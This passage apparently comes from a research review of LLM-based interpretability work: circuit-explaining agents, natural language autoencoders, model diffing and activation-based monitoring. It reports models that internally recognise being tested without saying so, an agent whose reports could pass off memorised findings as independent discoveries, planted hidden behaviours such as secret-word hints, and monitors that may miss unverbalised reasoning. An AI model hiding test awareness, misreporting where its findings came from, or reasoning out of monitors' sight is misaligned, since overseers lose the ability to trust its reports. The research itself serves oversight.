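In a related experiment, language models explained a program's actions instead of a model's internal features. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026), in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, built a simulated program that estimated electricity demand in Germany and adjusted generation to match. At each step, a language model received the program's latest reading, estimate and action, and explained the action in one sentence.

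The researchers added 600 megawatts to the readings for ten steps, which shifted the program's estimate by up to 490 megawatts, or about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini wrote 30 explanations between them during this period, none of which included any doubts about the data. GPT-4o described one action as "a routine response to a near-term demand uptick".

This shows that an explanation can be fluent and consistent with its input when the input is false, but the models may not have had a fair chance of detecting the error. The false readings were off by only about one and a half times the program's usual error, and the models saw one step at a time, so they could not compare the readings with a longer record. The prompt also included an instruction to focus on practical implications, "not the math". Raval and colleagues did not test larger errors or check whether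 a simple statistical alarm would have detected this one.

### Rediscovering what the model has read

Other agents explain how a model's components work together. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to explain circuits, which are groups of components that together perform a task. One circuit helps GPT-2 complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Human researchers had already identified and explained all six circuits in the test.

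The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received a list of the components in each circuit. For each component, it proposed three to five hypotheses, chose experiments and revised its ideas, making 14 tool calls on average. GPT-5 then matched its explanations with the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but so did a version that received a fixed set of results and could not run its own experiments.

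Memory may be part of the reason. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the Mary and John circuit without giving it any data, it listed the components and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled some of the published findings. For another circuit, which tracks what is in each of several boxes, Claude guessed a mechanism close to the published one. During the experiments, Claude never said that it recognized the Mary and John task. It also made mistakes and usually avoided the original paper's terms, so a reader of its reports could easily have taken its findings for independent discoveries.

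To test whether the agent used the experimental results, the researchers mixed them with scrambled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until scrambled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply, so the agent was using the results to some extent. Its accuracy at lower noise levels could have come from memory or from detecting the pattern despite the noise.

Scoring an agent against published work can also penalize correct but surprising findings. One paper described a component of another model as attending to the previous word. In 150 new passages, the component attended most to the previous word only 42% of the time. An agent that repeated the published description would have scored better than one that reported the 42% figure.

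Haklay and colleagues propose a way to check groupings of a model's components without relying on published opinion. If two components do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. They used the size of the change to measure how well each grouping held together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Experts' groupings scored 0.02 to 0.21, the agent's averaged −0.13 to 0.07, and random ones averaged −0.28 to −0.18. This method can verify the groupings but not the descriptions of them.

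### Translating activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that describes activations in text instead of using a fixed set of features. The method trains two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not mention this in its output.

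The method can name a concept that no researcher chose in advance, but its training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training continues, descriptions become more useful for predicting a model's behavior but also contain more unsupported details. One possible reason is that an invented detail is barely penalized if the rest of the description is enough to rebuild the activation. A language model's prior would tend to make such details plausible, and so harder to spot. Chen reports that a richer training signal limits the increase in unsupported details while keeping the gain in usefulness.

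Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, point out that descriptions can also be incomplete. In their method, one model reconstructs the original text from an activation and a second answers questions about the reconstruction, which people can inspect. The method recovered up to 17 percentage points more of the general meaning than the best earlier method, and up to 9 points more of the details.

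Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether tools that read activations help explain behavior that nobody planted. They first collected odd behaviors and found causes by experiment:

1. A model answers each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real users, 30 times.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out unexpected behavior.
3. It suggests causes, edits the prompt to test each one and counts how often the behavior still occurs.

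In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong output range for a function in a short piece of code in 26 of 30 answers. It gave the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The function's inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". After the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30 answers. This edit is a counterfactual experiment that shows what the model would have done with different names, regardless of how plausible the explanation sounds.

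Karvonen and colleagues then showed Claude Opus 4.8 an original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behavior substantially. In some runs it could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the tools helped on 1,294 claims about Gemma, where the change in ROC-AUC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004 across tools and settings and every difference could have been due to chance. Results were similar when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

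The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behavior but rarely connected them. When an edit did change the behavior, the natural language autoencoder's output stated the connection in only 0.6% of cases. The same kinds of tool had helped auditors find planted behaviors. Karvonen and colleagues suggest they helped there because planting a behavior leaves traces of a concept that is absent from the prompt, while the cause of an ordinary behavior is often already in the prompt.

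Karvonen and colleagues also questioned whether tools that translate a model's activations suggest causes that a language model would not guess without them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had described four cases in which translated activations pointed to the cause of a model's behavior. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. Karvonen and colleagues described only the behaviors to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, both trained before those findings appeared. In each case, the published cause was among the model's first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts.

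This is evidence against the view that priors keep models from thinking of the right explanation. Karvonen and colleagues expect a leading model will rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to find roughly the right cause, which would make testing the guesses the harder part. But four published cases is a small sample, and in each case someone had already noticed the behavior. In the larger test, a language model decided which behaviors were unexpected, so the test could not include any that the model overlooked.

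### Finding what changed between two models

Comparing a model with an earlier version can reveal changes that nobody thought to test for. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. Both start with two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from real users.

In the first method, a language model describes the differences between each pair of answers. A program groups similar descriptions, and a language model turns each group into a hypothesis, such as "the new version uses more tables". In the second method, a third model reads all the answers, and a sparse autoencoder records which of that model's internal features are active. A language model puts features into words only after a program has picked those whose frequency differs most between the two sets of answers.

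Kempf and colleagues tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts, using a language model as the judge:

frequency = pairs of answers in which the behavior appears / all pairs

accuracy = pairs in which the predicted model shows it more / pairs in which it appears

The two measures can differ greatly. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gave harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of 3.4% (17 of the 500 pairs).

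The methods had similar accuracy and frequency, but they described the differences at different levels:

| Comparison | Hypothesis from a language model | Hypothesis from internal features |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | The preview uses tables to organize information | The preview uses more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that make up tables |
| A model before and after training on risky financial advice | The retrained model gives unethical or dangerous advice | The retrained model uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful actions |

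A direct count confirmed that the share of Gemini's answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Each method also found differences that the other missed. Only the language model's hypotheses covered the much shorter answers from the model trained on risky advice, which averaged 68 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 496. Only the features directly identified the Gemini preview's greater use of mathematical notation. An auditor looking for changes in both tone and punctuation has reason to use both methods.

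In a third comparison, Kempf and colleagues used a model trained to assume that its user was female. Neither method found this assumption, but both reported real side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers. The researchers then found that the model had never expressed the assumption in its answers to these prompts, so no method that read only the answers could have found it.

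The researchers knew about this miss because they knew how the model had been trained. Kempf and colleagues stress that their evaluation scores only the hypotheses a method produces and cannot show which true differences it missed. Rare differences are especially easy to miss. If a behavior occurs on one prompt in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. Even if the sample contains one example, that may not be enough to form a group.

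Translating models' activations into text may reveal some differences between them that their answers do not. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) report largely positive results from using this approach to work out what a model's extra training was for. A translator trained on the original model also worked on lightly retrained versions, although less well for the largest model.

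*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on 12 models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. Translators made for the original models named the secret word at 14 to 27% of the positions examined. However, they might have inferred the word from hints in the nearby text rather than from the activation. The behaviors were also planted, and such tools have done better on planted behaviors than on natural ones.

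### Activation translations in monitoring

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to fully explain neural networks to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so a monitor that reads only what a model writes may miss more of what the model is doing.

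Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. According to Lindsey, the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Staff can investigate and dismiss an alert caused by an invented detail in a translation, but a translation that omits a sign of misbehavior may not trigger an alert.
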